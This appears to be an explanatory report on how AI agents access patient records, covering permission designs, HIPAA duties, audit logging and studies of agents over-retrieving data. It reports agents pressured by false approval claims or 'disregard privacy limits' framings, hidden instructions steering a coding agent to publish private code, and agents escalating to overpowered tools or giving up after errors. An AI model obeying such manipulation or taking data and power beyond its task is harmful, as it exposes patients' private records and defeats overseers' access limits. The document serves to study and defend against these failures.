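Suppose an agent is preparing an approval request for a knee scan, and the patient's chart has 2,000 entries. All the numbers here are invented. The chart contains 900 laboratory results, 400 vital signs, 300 notes, 150 prescriptions, 60 diagnoses, 40 imaging reports and 150 other entries. The insurer's criteria require 12 of the 2,000 entries: the knee diagnosis, an X-ray report, two prescriptions for painkillers, two orthopaedic notes and six physiotherapy notes.

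| Mechanism | How the clinic sets it | Entries the agent could read | Needed entries among them | Other patients' charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Opens everything | 2,000 | 12 | All of them |
| Role-based access | All diagnoses, prescriptions, imaging reports and notes | 550 | 12 | The same types of entry |
| SMART scopes | One patient; the same four types, but only diagnoses made at visits | 525 | 12 | None |
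| Attribute-based rule | The same four types, from orthopaedics, physiotherapy and radiology in the past year, for patients with an open request | 40 | 11 | Matching entries for patients with open requests |
| Task token | Entries from nine visits about the knee, for one hour | 24 | 12 | None |
| Pre-execution gate | Each call must match the insurer's criteria | 12 | 12 | None |

The scopes barely reduce the number of entries the agent can read in this chart, because 300 of them are notes and the standard filter can't distinguish one department's notes from another's. The scopes mainly help by blocking access to every other patient's chart.

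The attribute-based rule leaves out one of the painkiller prescriptions the agent needs, because the patient's family doctor wrote it and the rule excludes family medicine. The insurer might then refuse the scan for lack of evidence, so a rule can also be too narrow. The task token includes the prescription because it covers the visit to the family doctor, but it also includes whatever else the doctor recorded that day, such as a note about diabetes. It also requires someone to identify the nine visits before the agent starts.

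The gate can narrow access to 12 entries only if its criteria are right and the entries have labels that let it select them without opening them. HIPAA does not require the clinic to narrow access that far. The role that opens 550 entries could comply if the clinic had good reasons for it, though that breadth is harder to justify when the clinic's own software could easily apply a narrower limit.

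### Notes that mix needed and unneeded facts

Even the 12 entries can contain more than the agent needs. One of the orthopaedic notes might mention the patient's drinking, and every mechanism in the table either releases the whole note or withholds it.

A hospital can deny the agent access to notes and have a person select the relevant passages. The Argonaut draft's page on scopes, also titled *Constraint*, gives this as an example of what an issuer can do by omitting a record type. This is the safest option, but it gives much of the work back to staff.

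Automatic redaction addresses a different problem from deciding which details a task needs. Neupane and colleagues tested a tool that redacts identifying and clinical details regardless of the task, and it found 97.6% of the items it was designed to detect in 500 notes with artificial identifiers. In their example, it replaces a patient's cancer diagnosis with a placeholder, but an insurer needs the diagnosis to approve treatment.

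A third possibility is a separate program that reads the note and gives the agent only the sentences about the knee. The hospital would still be using the whole note, so it would need a policy that covers that use. But if the program ran on the hospital's own servers, the rest of the note would not reach the agent or the outside company that runs its model.

### Needs that emerge, other agents, memory and writing

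Sometimes an agent discovers that it needs one record only while reading another. A physiotherapy note might mention that the patient has a pacemaker, which affects whether an MRI scan is safe. The agent then has a good reason to open a cardiology record that nobody would have listed in advance. If its permissions are fixed, the clinic must either make them broad from the start or have the agent stop and ask for access. If the agent asks often, staff may not review each request carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, although many of those requests may have been reasonable.

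An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent with wider access. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that an agent should have only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation, including the user. Suppose a clerk may read billing records and orthopaedic notes, the approvals agent may read only orthopaedic notes, and a summarising agent can normally read all notes. If the clerk's request goes through the approvals agent to the summarising agent, the summarising agent can open only orthopaedic notes.

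That rule controls what the summarising agent can fetch. The approvals agent could still paste a note into the summarising agent's instructions, and the summarising agent would need no permission to read it there. The hospital therefore has to limit what agents send each other as well as what they can fetch.

Ending an agent's access does not remove what it has already read. AWS's design keeps each session's memory separate, removes identifiers before long-term storage and deletes the memory after 30 days. Tallam suggests a stricter rule for business agents: an agent that has opened one customer's records can't open another's in the same session. A hospital could apply this rule to patients, which would stop one patient's details from appearing in another's letter. An agent that checks a whole day's claims would then need a new session for each patient.

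Write access needs its own limits. A hospital can withhold it by leaving the letters c, u and d, which stand for create, update and delete, out of a SMART scope. If the agent has to write, AWS's design pauses high-risk actions, such as submitting a decision, until a person approves them.

Approval rules can have gaps. Tallam describes an agent that needs approval to email outsiders but not to send them the same details in a calendar invitation. A hospital can close this gap by requiring approval for any action that sends information outside, whichever tool the agent uses. An agent can also spread PHI within the hospital. If it copies a psychiatric detail into a billing comment, everyone with access to billing comments can read it.

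### Filtering before retrieval

Three designs from 2026 try to fit access to the task more closely. Before a search runs, Tallam's design controls what the search can return. Tallam argues that checking the agent's output afterwards is too late in health care, because the minimum necessary principle governs what the agent may see.

In this design, one component examines the agent's plan, the chain of people and agents behind the request, and the earlier actions in the session. It then directs controls in four places: the network, the identity system, the machine the agent runs on, and the data. For example, if an agent is summarising a patient's cardiology history through a connection that opens every chart, the data control restricts the search to that patient's relevant records. The component can also change the details of a call, delay it, refer it to a person or reverse a completed action.

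Tallam built the part that makes the decisions and found that each decision took a few millionths of a second. The complete design has not been tested with a working agent. The measurement also excludes working out which records are relevant, the most important step for patient records. Tallam expects sorting records one by one to be slow and proposes doing some of it in advance.

### Disclosure by purpose

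Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Share No More Than the Request Requires*, separate the facts a requester may see from the facts needed to answer the request. A rule first permits or denies each fact, based on the requester's relationship to the patient and the stated purpose. The system then looks for the smallest set of permitted facts that is enough to answer the request.

In their example, a cardiologist's agent asks whether a patient's medications could interact. The hospital holds ten facts:

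1. The rule denies three of them: a diagnosis of depression, a psychiatric session note and a bill.
2. The system matches the remaining seven against the question, which it has translated into a need for current prescriptions, doses and allergies.
3. It drops the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, because the question did not ask for diagnoses.
4. It releases six facts: two drugs, their doses, a penicillin allergy and a link to the visit.

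Khanzadeh and colleagues point out that the third step may be a mistake. The patient takes one of the drugs for the irregular heartbeat, and a cardiologist may need to know that to judge the risk. The quality of the released set depends on how well the system translates the question. They do not solve this problem and have not tested the design.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent's access should grow and shrink while it works. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more within limits that its owner has set. Loans expire, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in their example. Each loan draws on a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees the price before it chooses a tool. The charge per minute is:

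ρ = s × Σ(h × w)

The factor w is the power of each borrowed permission, set at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h rises when the agent keeps asking for more. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, in the example untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to send information out or change something. It is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses the third, however much budget is left.

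That refusal would apply to an agent seeking approval for a knee scan, because the agent reads sensitive records, encounters text from outsiders in charts, such as patients' messages, and must send information to an insurer. Parkinson and colleagues accept that some legitimate work will need the owner's approval for each use, or a trusted step that cleans the material and passes it to a separate session. For the knee scan, the agent could prepare the draft and a staff member could send it.

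The pricing also suits code better than patient records. Reading has the lowest price of any action, and the system accounts for confidentiality only through the factor s. In a short simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, a hidden instruction tells a coding agent to collect private code and publish it. The system refuses both attempts to publish, but the agent keeps requesting access after the first refusal and ends up with access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The hospital equivalent would be eight charts that the agent had no reason to open. The simulation uses made-up settings, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether real models would respond to the prices.

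### Emergency override

Narrow access can harm patients. A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for someone to adjust a permission, and the cardiologist in Neupane and colleagues' example would lose access at 6 p.m. A filter can also remove something important without the doctor knowing, like the missing diagnosis in the drug-interaction example.

The objection is strongest for treatment, where a hospital's policy can already give treating staff and their agents access to the full chart. The tightest limits suit payment and administration, where a request for a knee scan can usually wait an hour while a person grants an exception.

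Section 164.312(a)(2)(ii) of the Security Rule requires procedures for obtaining necessary electronic PHI in an emergency but does not prescribe a method. Many hospitals use an override known as "breaking the glass," in which a clinician who is blocked from a chart states a reason, the system opens the chart immediately, and someone reviews the access later. Requiring permission first would delay that access. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a request to the owner lapses after 30 minutes without an answer, which may be fine for a software project but not for an emergency department.

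An override for an agent needs further limits. An identified clinician should have to trigger it through the record system, because an agent can't reliably tell a real emergency from a false claim of one in its input. Under the strictest written policy Lee and colleagues tested, the remaining unneeded access occurred only when the user overrode the policy or claimed to have approval. The override should also cover only one patient and expire soon, and the agent should not carry what it read into later tasks.

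Reviewing overrides keeps them from becoming the routine way to get access. The reviewer needs to know whether the clinician was treating the patient, whether the reason was plausible and what the agent opened, so the log must distinguish the agent's access from the clinician's. Repeated overrides may also mean that the ordinary permissions are too narrow. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that when an agent repeatedly uses the same temporary permission, the system should propose adding it to the baseline, and that it should also propose removing permissions the agent never uses. They leave the decision to the owner because frequent use is evidence that the agent needs the access, but not that permanent access is safe.

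## Do AI agents take only the patient data they need?

Whether an AI agent takes only the patient data it needs depends on the model and on how the user words the request. In the most direct test so far, two of five models almost never retrieved patient identifiers they did not need. The other three retrieved them in about 10% to 24% of trials, though rarely after a plain request.

### An experiment with traceable identifiers

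Lee and colleagues ran this test on 100 synthetic patients. Each record had a history of diagnoses, medications and laboratory results, plus false identifiers such as a name, a Social Security number and a telephone number. If one of these identifiers appeared in an agent's answer, the researchers could trace it to the patient it came from.

The agent had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers or dates. The third returned ten kinds of identifier at once. Its description included an instruction to use it only when a task explicitly required information such as identity or insurance details. Every trial included this warning, so the experiment didn't test an agent without one.

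Five of the nine tasks needed no identifiers: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medication, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four needed one, for example to confirm a date of birth or look up a record number.

Lee and colleagues tested four levels of standing instruction:

1. an adversarial prompt that told the agent to gather everything with every tool before answering
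2. an ordinary prompt for a diagnostic assistant, with no mention of privacy
3. a short instruction to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary
4. a written institutional policy, based on the minimum necessary standard, that restricted the identifier tool

They also framed each request in up to seven ways. One was a plain request. In three others, the user claimed to be a senior auditor, asked for a particular data format, or claimed there was an emergency. In the last three, the user directly pressed the agent to break the rules by telling it to disregard privacy limits, telling it to retrieve the full record first, or falsely claiming that someone had already approved every tool call.

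Each full run had 22,000 trials, and 14,000 of them used the tasks that needed no identifiers. Three models completed five runs each, with the framings reworded each time, and the other two completed one run each. The total was 17 runs and 374,000 trials.

### Counting unneeded and silent access

In each trial, the model first chose its tools and received the data. It then wrote an answer from that data alone and could make no further tool calls. This let the researchers compare what the model retrieved with what it disclosed.

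Two main rates cover the tasks that needed no identifiers. The tool invocation rate is the share of trials in which the agent called the identifier tool. The silent access rate is the share of trials in which it called the tool but no tracer appeared in the answer.

Suppose an agent completes 200 such trials. It calls the identifier tool in 30 of them, so the tool invocation rate is 30/200, or 15%. An identifier appears in 12 of those 30 answers. Someone who read only the answers would miss the other 18 calls, so the silent access rate is 18/200, or 9%.

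The tool invocation rate is the better measure of excess access. The silent access rate measures how much of that access a check of the answers would miss, so an agent that printed a Social Security number in every answer would have a rate of zero. The researchers treat the silent access rate as an upper bound because their scanner looked for fixed strings and could overlook a paraphrased identifier.

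### What the five models did

The first two columns of figures average the three non-adversarial instruction levels.

| Model | Unneeded calls to the identifier tool | Silent access | Silent access under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

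Under the strictest policy, the first three models still called the identifier tool needlessly in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. Depending on the model, 48% to 93% of those calls were not evident from the answer. A hospital that audited only the answers could therefore have missed nearly all of those needless calls by one model.

GPT-5.5 called the identifier tool needlessly in 20.9% of trials when instructed to gather everything, but in only 0.5% with the ordinary prompt and never with either privacy instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 made no unneeded calls, even when instructed to gather everything. But with the short privacy instruction, it failed to call the tool in 15.4% of the trials that required it (about 308 of 2,000), an error that a test counting only unneeded calls would miss.

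### How users talked agents into it

The framing of the request strongly affected the results. Across the three non-adversarial levels, the first three models in the table called the identifier tool in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials after a plain request, and in 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed approval. The trials were split equally among seven framings, so the averages in the table partly reflect how many manipulative framings the researchers chose to include. DeepSeek's 24.4% average therefore does not predict how often it would overreach in response to a clerk's plain request.

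Models also differed in which framing got past the strictest policy. False approval accounted for 191 of Qwen3.6-Plus's 216 silent accesses and 60 of DeepSeek's 77. It accounted for none of GPT-OSS-120b's 39, and 38 of those came after the instruction to disregard privacy limits. A hospital therefore can't assume that an agent that passes a test with one framing will withstand another. False approval is also a realistic risk, because staff who do have approval would say so in much the same words.

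Four of the models returned some of their reasoning. In one trial, Qwen3.6-Plus acknowledged that the policy restricted the identifier tool but treated the user's instruction as overriding the policy. In between 8.4% and 29.5% of the traces that ended in an unneeded call, the model acknowledged that the tool held PHI. In many of the others, it cited the user's instructions or a plan to collect everything before answering. This evidence is weak because the two models that classified the traces agreed only 54% of the time on the category for acknowledging PHI, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice.

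### Three gates and two kinds of error

Lee and colleagues then tested whether a pre-execution gate could stop the remaining unneeded calls. They used 5,188 identifier-tool calls that DeepSeek had proposed under the strictest policy, 1,356 of them unneeded and 3,832 needed. They ran three gates on these calls without giving the gates the data the tool would return.

| Who or what judged the call | Unneeded calls allowed | Needed calls blocked |
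|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging its own calls | 12 of 1,356 (0.9%) | 48 of 3,832 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 of 3,832 (0.6%) |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

The first kind of error exposes data without a reason, and the second stops legitimate work, such as checking a patient's insurance number. Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.7% of the trials that needed no identifiers. DeepSeek's own gate reduced this to about 0.02%, and the other two gates reduced it to zero.

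Lee and colleagues describe these results as an upper bound because all three gates received the criterion the researchers had used to label the tasks. The fixed rule read the labels, so it could not make a mistake. A hospital would have to write its own criterion, and its tasks would be less clear-cut.

The researchers checked for wrongly blocked calls only with plain and urgent requests. They also did not test whether an agent would retry after a refusal or look for another way to get the data.

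A fixed rule is enough when the type of task is already specified in the hospital's software, as it would be for an agent that only checks drug interactions. A second model is useful when the purpose must be inferred from free text. But that model also reads the user's request and the first model's reasoning, which in a real hospital could contain PHI.

### How far the results apply to a hospital

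The experiment counted only identifiers, which is its most important limit. Calls to the two clinical tools did not affect either rate, so an agent that retrieved every laboratory result to check one drug interaction would still have scored zero. The minimum necessary standard also covers that clinical information, although a needless call does not automatically violate it.

Real visit notes also mix identifiers with clinical data, which the experiment kept separate. Even with that separation, an agent that needed only a date of birth also received the Social Security number, and the researchers counted that call as necessary.

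The experimental tools answered every request, whereas a hospital's software can refuse access or fail. The researchers decided which tasks needed identifiers without asking clinicians to check. The ranking in the table is provisional because they ran the models with different reasoning settings and ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only once each. Repetition may matter, since *AgentCIScope* (2026), a benchmark with 936 tasks and 12 agents, found that privacy leaks increased when agents repeated their tasks.

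### When a broader option is within reach

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could choose between a narrow and a broad way to do the same job. It used 1,182 synthetic cases from 16 domains, including health care. In each case, the agent could finish the task within a minimum scope the researchers had set beforehand. In some cases an agent could request two laboratory fields or every field about the patient. In others it could load today's vital signs or the full history. No user tried to manipulate the agent.

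In PrivacyPeek, all ten models acquired data outside the minimum scope, in between 7% and 52% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 (52%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (48%) had the highest rates, in contrast to Claude Opus 4.8's zero in the identifier experiment. Opus 4.8 is a later model, which may explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues' identifier tool also carried a warning, while only one of PrivacyPeek's seven kinds of case displayed an explicit confidentiality notice. Agents may respect a restriction they can see but still take too much data when nothing marks it as off limits.

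In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents six tools in each of 544 scenarios. Any of the six could finish the task, but three were more powerful than necessary. The researchers counted how often an agent used one of those three before trying all three less powerful tools. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues cite this result in their case for elastic permissions.

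In the health care scenarios, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.6% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The extra power could involve skipping an approval step rather than getting more data. Only 99 of the 544 scenarios across all fields were mainly about exposing too much data, and in those the rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

Much of the overreach followed technical faults. The lower-powered tools were set to return temporary errors, such as a server being briefly unavailable. GPT-5.2 chose an overpowered tool first in only five scenarios. It switched to an overpowered tool after trying one lower-powered tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. Hospital software also has outages, so a hospital could miss this behaviour if it tested its agent only when the software was working normally.

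Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their use of overpowered tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such training method to two small models. Both became much better at refusing, but one model's use of overpowered tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at overpowered tool use worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

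### Instructions work better with labels

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of change with five open-weight models. In each of 55 tasks, the agent could get the same missing fact by asking the user, consulting a public source or opening a confidential account, such as a mailbox or medical record.

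The agents opened the confidential source in 30% of the runs in which they completed the task. Telling them to prefer the least intrusive source lowered this rate by only about one percentage point. Labeling each source by how intrusive it was lowered it by about seven points, and doing both lowered it by 15. The rate rose to 45% when the user was unavailable, so agents that work overnight, with no one to answer questions, may be more likely to open confidential records.

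Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios in October with eight models. They added a note to each tool stating whether it could read, write or administer, and giving it a cost from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rate of premature overreach fell from 38.4% to 19.1% with the notes, to 9.9% with an instruction to use the least power necessary, and to 2.9% with both.

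With the notes alone, agents often tried every lower-powered tool once, got an error each time and then used an overpowered one, although retrying any of the lower-powered tools would have worked. The instruction prevented more of the overreach, probably because it told agents to retry first. Even with both measures, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without using an overpowered tool. Notes and instructions are easy to add, but a hospital would still need permissions that the agent cannot ignore.

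### Data that tools return and agents pass on

An agent can also receive more data than it needs after a sensible request. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) follows a fictional woman's assistant through 62 tasks. In one, she asks it to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant checks her calendar and email, and the results include fertility appointments and messages about IVF.

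Across seven models, 24% to 40% of final outputs contained a privacy violation, but 82% to 94% of tasks involved one at some point. Many violations occurred because a tool returned more than the task required, and others because the user's instruction revealed too much. A more careful model would not fix either problem, so developers would have to make tools return less data and users would have to include less information in their instructions.

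The high figures depend partly on the counting method. When a language model judged each flow of information in context, GPT-4.1's rate in the steps before its output was 92%, compared with 61% when a keyword search was used. The gap between outputs and earlier steps is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The figures also come from a personal assistant's mailbox, so they may not apply to a hospital's record system.

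Agents that work in teams can also send each other more patient data than the task needs. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent, then returned an appointment confirmation containing no excess data. They tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 1,000 scenarios, a quarter of them in health care. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, and the task needed only three of them.

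In 62.4% of the health care runs, the final answer contained no unneeded data, but the agents had passed some to each other or put it in their shared memory. That was the highest rate among the four fields tested. Across all fields, messages between agents contained unneeded data in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large.

Without any attack, messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of the main runs but in only 28% to 35% of cases in a smaller test of four agent frameworks. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in the main runs, but the 69.3% figure comes from runs without attacks. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, though even the smaller test found leaks in more than a quarter of cases.

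### Malicious instructions and newer models

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, all the pressure came from the user or the standing instructions. Someone could also hide an instruction in the record, for example in a patient's message to the clinic, and the agent would read it along with the rest.

Medical tests of this kind of attack have mostly examined the model's answers. *MPIB* (2026) measures how much clinical harm the responses of 13 models could do. Some of its 9,697 test items include malicious instructions in the text a model retrieves. *What the model knows but does not say* (November 2026) planted instructions in clinical notes and images to make a model omit a disease or favour certain drugs. Neither measures whether a planted instruction makes an agent open more records.

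AgentLeak comes closer, because half of its scenarios included an attack. When the attack corrupted what an agent read through its tools, at least one protected field leaked in 78.9% of tests. But leaks were nearly as common without an attack, so this figure is poor evidence of how much attacks add. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often an instruction hidden in one patient's chart leads an agent to open another patient's chart.

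The newest models also haven't been tested. Lee and colleagues ran their tests between 25 May and 15 June 2026, and developers have since replaced the leading models. The October rerun by Parkinson and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are older still. Newer models may well take less data they don't need, but a hospital would have to test that on the model it uses, and again after each update.

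### Does less access mean worse answers?

AI agents seem to take patient identifiers they don't need. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the agents' clinical answers on a four-point scale without telling it which agents had called the identifier tool. Average scores were about the same with and without the call for all three models compared, and the results rule out an overall benefit from the call of more than about 0.15 points.

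DeepSeek scored 0.86 points higher with the call when the user falsely claimed approval. Part of that difference arose because, without the call, a quarter of its responses contained only the code for a tool call and no clinical text. A second model's scores agreed only modestly with GPT-5.4's, so a small benefit is still possible. It would be surprising, though, because a patient's passport number has no obvious bearing on kidney disease.

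Results from PrivacyPeek suggest that much of the agents' access to unneeded data was avoidable. Among the strongest models, GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of tasks and took unneeded data in 20.6% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 86.5% and took it in 52.0%. Models that completed more tasks did tend to take more unneeded data, which might suggest a trade-off, but weak models could produce that pattern simply by failing to open files.

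An agent that avoids overpowered tools can still fail by giving up. In the October rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used an overpowered tool but completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each lower-powered tool once, ran into the temporary errors and reported that it could not finish. The instruction to use the least power and retry raised its completion rate to 32.0% and reduced its use of overpowered tools. But the completion rates of Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B fell by about five percentage points with the instruction and notes combined.

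In 120 AgentLeak scenarios, a filter that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, with a modest drop in task success from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the additional failures were in tasks that required agents to share data legitimately, so a filter that recognised those needs might cause fewer.

The trade-off is harder for clinical information, because an agent may need a record that nobody listed in advance. Liu and colleagues found that poor retrieval caused some of the failures in their realistic consultation tasks, as did errors in reasoning and in carrying out actions. Restricting an agent to the records someone expects to matter could add to those failures.

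Researchers could directly test how much patient data an agent needs by giving it the same clinical tasks several times, each time with fewer record types or a shorter date range, and counting its medical errors. They already have most of the tools to do this. For example, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) logs every retrieval an agent makes from a database of hospital records, though it uses the logs to check whether the evidence supports the agent's report. Hospitals have good evidence for withholding identifiers in clinical reasoning tasks, but without such a test they have much less evidence about how much of the rest of the chart they can safely withhold.

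## What must be logged when an agent reads a record?

HIPAA requires hospitals to record activity in their systems, but it doesn't list what a log entry must contain. A hospital can check which records its AI agent opened only if a system logged each read when it happened.

| Duty | What it requires | Does it cover an AI agent's internal reads? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit controls, 164.312(b) | Mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems with electronic PHI | Yes |
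| Activity review, 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) | Procedures for regularly reviewing logs and similar records | Yes |
| Accounting of disclosures, 164.528 | A list of certain disclosures over the past six years, if the patient asks | No |
| Retention, 164.316(b)(2)(i) | Keeping Security Rule policies and required documentation for six years | It covers the logging policy, but probably not the raw log |

### Recording and reviewing activity

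The audit controls standard, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, applies to activity in systems that "contain or use" electronic PHI. It applies regardless of who or what caused the activity, so it covers reads by an AI agent as well as reads by a clerk. Systems that use PHI include the agent's own platform and the tool server, so a log in the EHR alone may not be enough. The standard also binds business associates, so an agent vendor has to record activity in its own systems.

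HHS's *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) confirms that the Security Rule does not specify what information to collect or how often to review it. Each organisation decides this based on its risk analysis and what its technology can do. HHS's examples of audit trails include one that records log-ons and another that records which files a user opened and which records the user read, edited or deleted. An agent may log on once and then read a thousand charts, so a hospital that kept only log-on records would have little record of what the agent did.

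Organisations must also regularly review the activity they record, although the rule, in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, does not define "regularly". HHS's January 2025 proposal to revise the Security Rule, published in the Federal Register, describes a case at Montefiore Medical Center in which an employee sold the PHI of more than 12,000 people. HHS attributed this partly to a potential failure to record and examine system activity.

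### What patients can find out

An accounting of disclosures will not show a patient that an agent read her chart, because an internal read is a use, not a disclosure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020) also excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, among others. Unless the November 2026 rule changes this, the exclusions cover most of what agents send out, including requests for insurers' approval.

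Some disclosures by agents belong in an accounting. If an agent reports a measles case to a health department, the hospital must be able to tell the patient the date, the recipient, what PHI it disclosed and why. The same appears to apply if an agent sends a patient's notes to the wrong insurer, since none of the exclusions covers that mistake.

HHS's *Right to an accounting of disclosures* says the Privacy Rule does not require covered entities to document information they use or disclose for treatment, payment or operations. The Security Rule's audit controls still apply, so this exemption does not give developers permission to leave an agent's reads unlogged.

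In 2009, Congress tried to widen the accounting through the HITECH Act, which removed the exclusion for treatment, payment and operations when a disclosure goes through an EHR and directed HHS to specify what organisations must record. In the Federal Register (2011), HHS proposed going further with a report showing patients who had accessed their electronic records, including internal reads. Some covered entities had told HHS that patients withdrew requests for an accounting once they learned that it would not reveal snooping by staff. The 2020 text of section 164.528 still contains the exclusion and lists no amendment after 2002, so HHS had not put either change into the regulation by 2020.

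### Does the six-year rule cover raw logs?

Under eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*, an organisation must keep its Security Rule policies for six years. It must also keep a record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires it to document. People disagree about whether a log entry is that kind of record.

Schellman, a compliance assessor, describes the arguments for and against treating audit logs as documentation that must be retained. HHS calls an audit trail a record of system activity, so every entry could count as documentation of an activity. However, HHS's 2017 guidance on audit controls does not mention a retention period for logs. Neupane and colleagues take the broader reading and store their agent's outputs to meet what they call a six-year mandate.

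Under the narrow view, a hospital would have to keep its logging policy for six years but could choose how long to keep raw entries. This view fits the text better because the audit controls standard requires organisations to "record and examine" activity and does not use the word "document". Other parts of the Security Rule do use it, such as the duty to document security incidents and their outcomes. HHS's 2025 proposal would weaken this argument by expressly requiring organisations to document every activity that the Security Rule requires. HHS calls this change a clarification, so the agency may already hold the broad view.

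On either view, a hospital needs to keep some information from the log for six years, including the documentation of a security incident and the information needed for an accounting of disclosures. The accounting information falls under a similar Privacy Rule provision, which Bricker Graydon reproduces. The hospital can't know in advance which entries it will need, so the cautious choice is to keep a compact log of every read for six years. It should not rely on a vendor's copy, which may last only 30 days, as OpenAI's compliance logs do.

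### Why ordinary logs fall short

In 2010, organisations told HHS that their EHR logs usually showed who opened a record, which record they opened, the date and time, and the part of the software they used. Most systems did not automatically capture the purpose of the access. Products have changed since then, but a log of this kind can work reasonably well for employees, because someone can use the name to look up the employee's job and manager, and can ask the employee why they opened the record.

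Access logging works poorly when several agents share an account. Suppose the log shows that "AI service" opened 3,000 charts on Tuesday. A reviewer can't tell which agent opened a particular chart, which employee asked for it, or what the task was. An employee could use the agent to look up a colleague's chart without their own name appearing in the log.

If the agent works through a clerk's login, the log records every read under the clerk's name, including reads of notes the clerk never saw, and the clerk could face discipline for them.

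Delegation between agents makes logging harder. Tallam notes that existing access systems typically keep only the most recent caller in a chain of delegation. If an approvals agent asks a summarising agent to fetch a note, the log may name only the summarising agent.

HHS's 2025 proposal would partly address the problem by requiring a unique identifier for every technology asset, including software programs. HHS wants organisations to be able to track unauthorised activity, including when people with valid access open PHI their jobs do not require. A related proposal, summarised in ArentFox Schiff's *Proposed Changes to the HIPAA Security Rule*, would require technical controls that "record and identify" activity.

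An agent can read records without mentioning them in its answer, so reviewers can't rely on the answer to fill gaps in the access record and may need two logs. The EHR's log shows which records the agent received, while the agent platform's log shows the task and who requested it. If the two logs don't share an identifier for each run, reviewers have to match entries by time, which becomes unreliable when several runs overlap.

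### A sample log entry

Lee and colleagues recommend adding agents' tool calls, with the purpose and task of each, to the access logs that health systems already keep. FHIR's record type for log entries, AuditEvent, can hold this information. The sample below uses FHIR Release 4 and invented values. It records an AI agent reading a patient's record once while seeking approval for a knee scan. AuditEvent uses "agent" for any participant, human or software, so the sample lists both a clerk and the AI agent under that name.

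| What to record | AuditEvent element | Sample value | Status under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | `recorded` | 3 December 2026, 14:07:22 | Implied |
| AI agent and version | `agent.who` | Approvals agent 3.2 | Good practice; the 2025 proposal would require an identifier |
| Person it acts for | `agent.who`, with `requestor` set to true | Billing clerk 208 | A unique identifier is required for each user; linking it to the agent's read is good practice |
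| Patient | `entity.what` | Patient 4471 | Implied |
| Purpose | `purposeOfEvent` | HPAYMT, the code for health care payment | Good practice |
| Task | `entity.what` | Approval request 881, knee scan | Good practice |
| Data requested | `entity.query` | Physiotherapy notes since 1 June 2026 | Good practice |
| Data returned | `entity.what` | Notes 61 to 66, with version numbers | Implied in outline; this detail is good practice |
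| Decision | `outcome` and `agent.policy` | Allowed under knee-scan rule 7 | Good practice |
| Run and call | `entity.detail` | Run 5192, call 4 | Good practice |

"Implied" means that HIPAA does not name the field, but a hospital could hardly examine activity without it. The last column applies to internal reads. If the agent makes a disclosure that must be included in an accounting of disclosures, HIPAA requires the hospital to document the date, recipient, purpose and a brief description of the data.

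Recording both the request and the result helps a reviewer find the cause of excess access. If the agent requested six notes and received the whole chart, the tool is at fault, but if it requested the whole chart, the problem is in the agent or its instructions. Recording the versions of the agent and the note also matters, because an update can change what the agent opens and someone may edit the note later.

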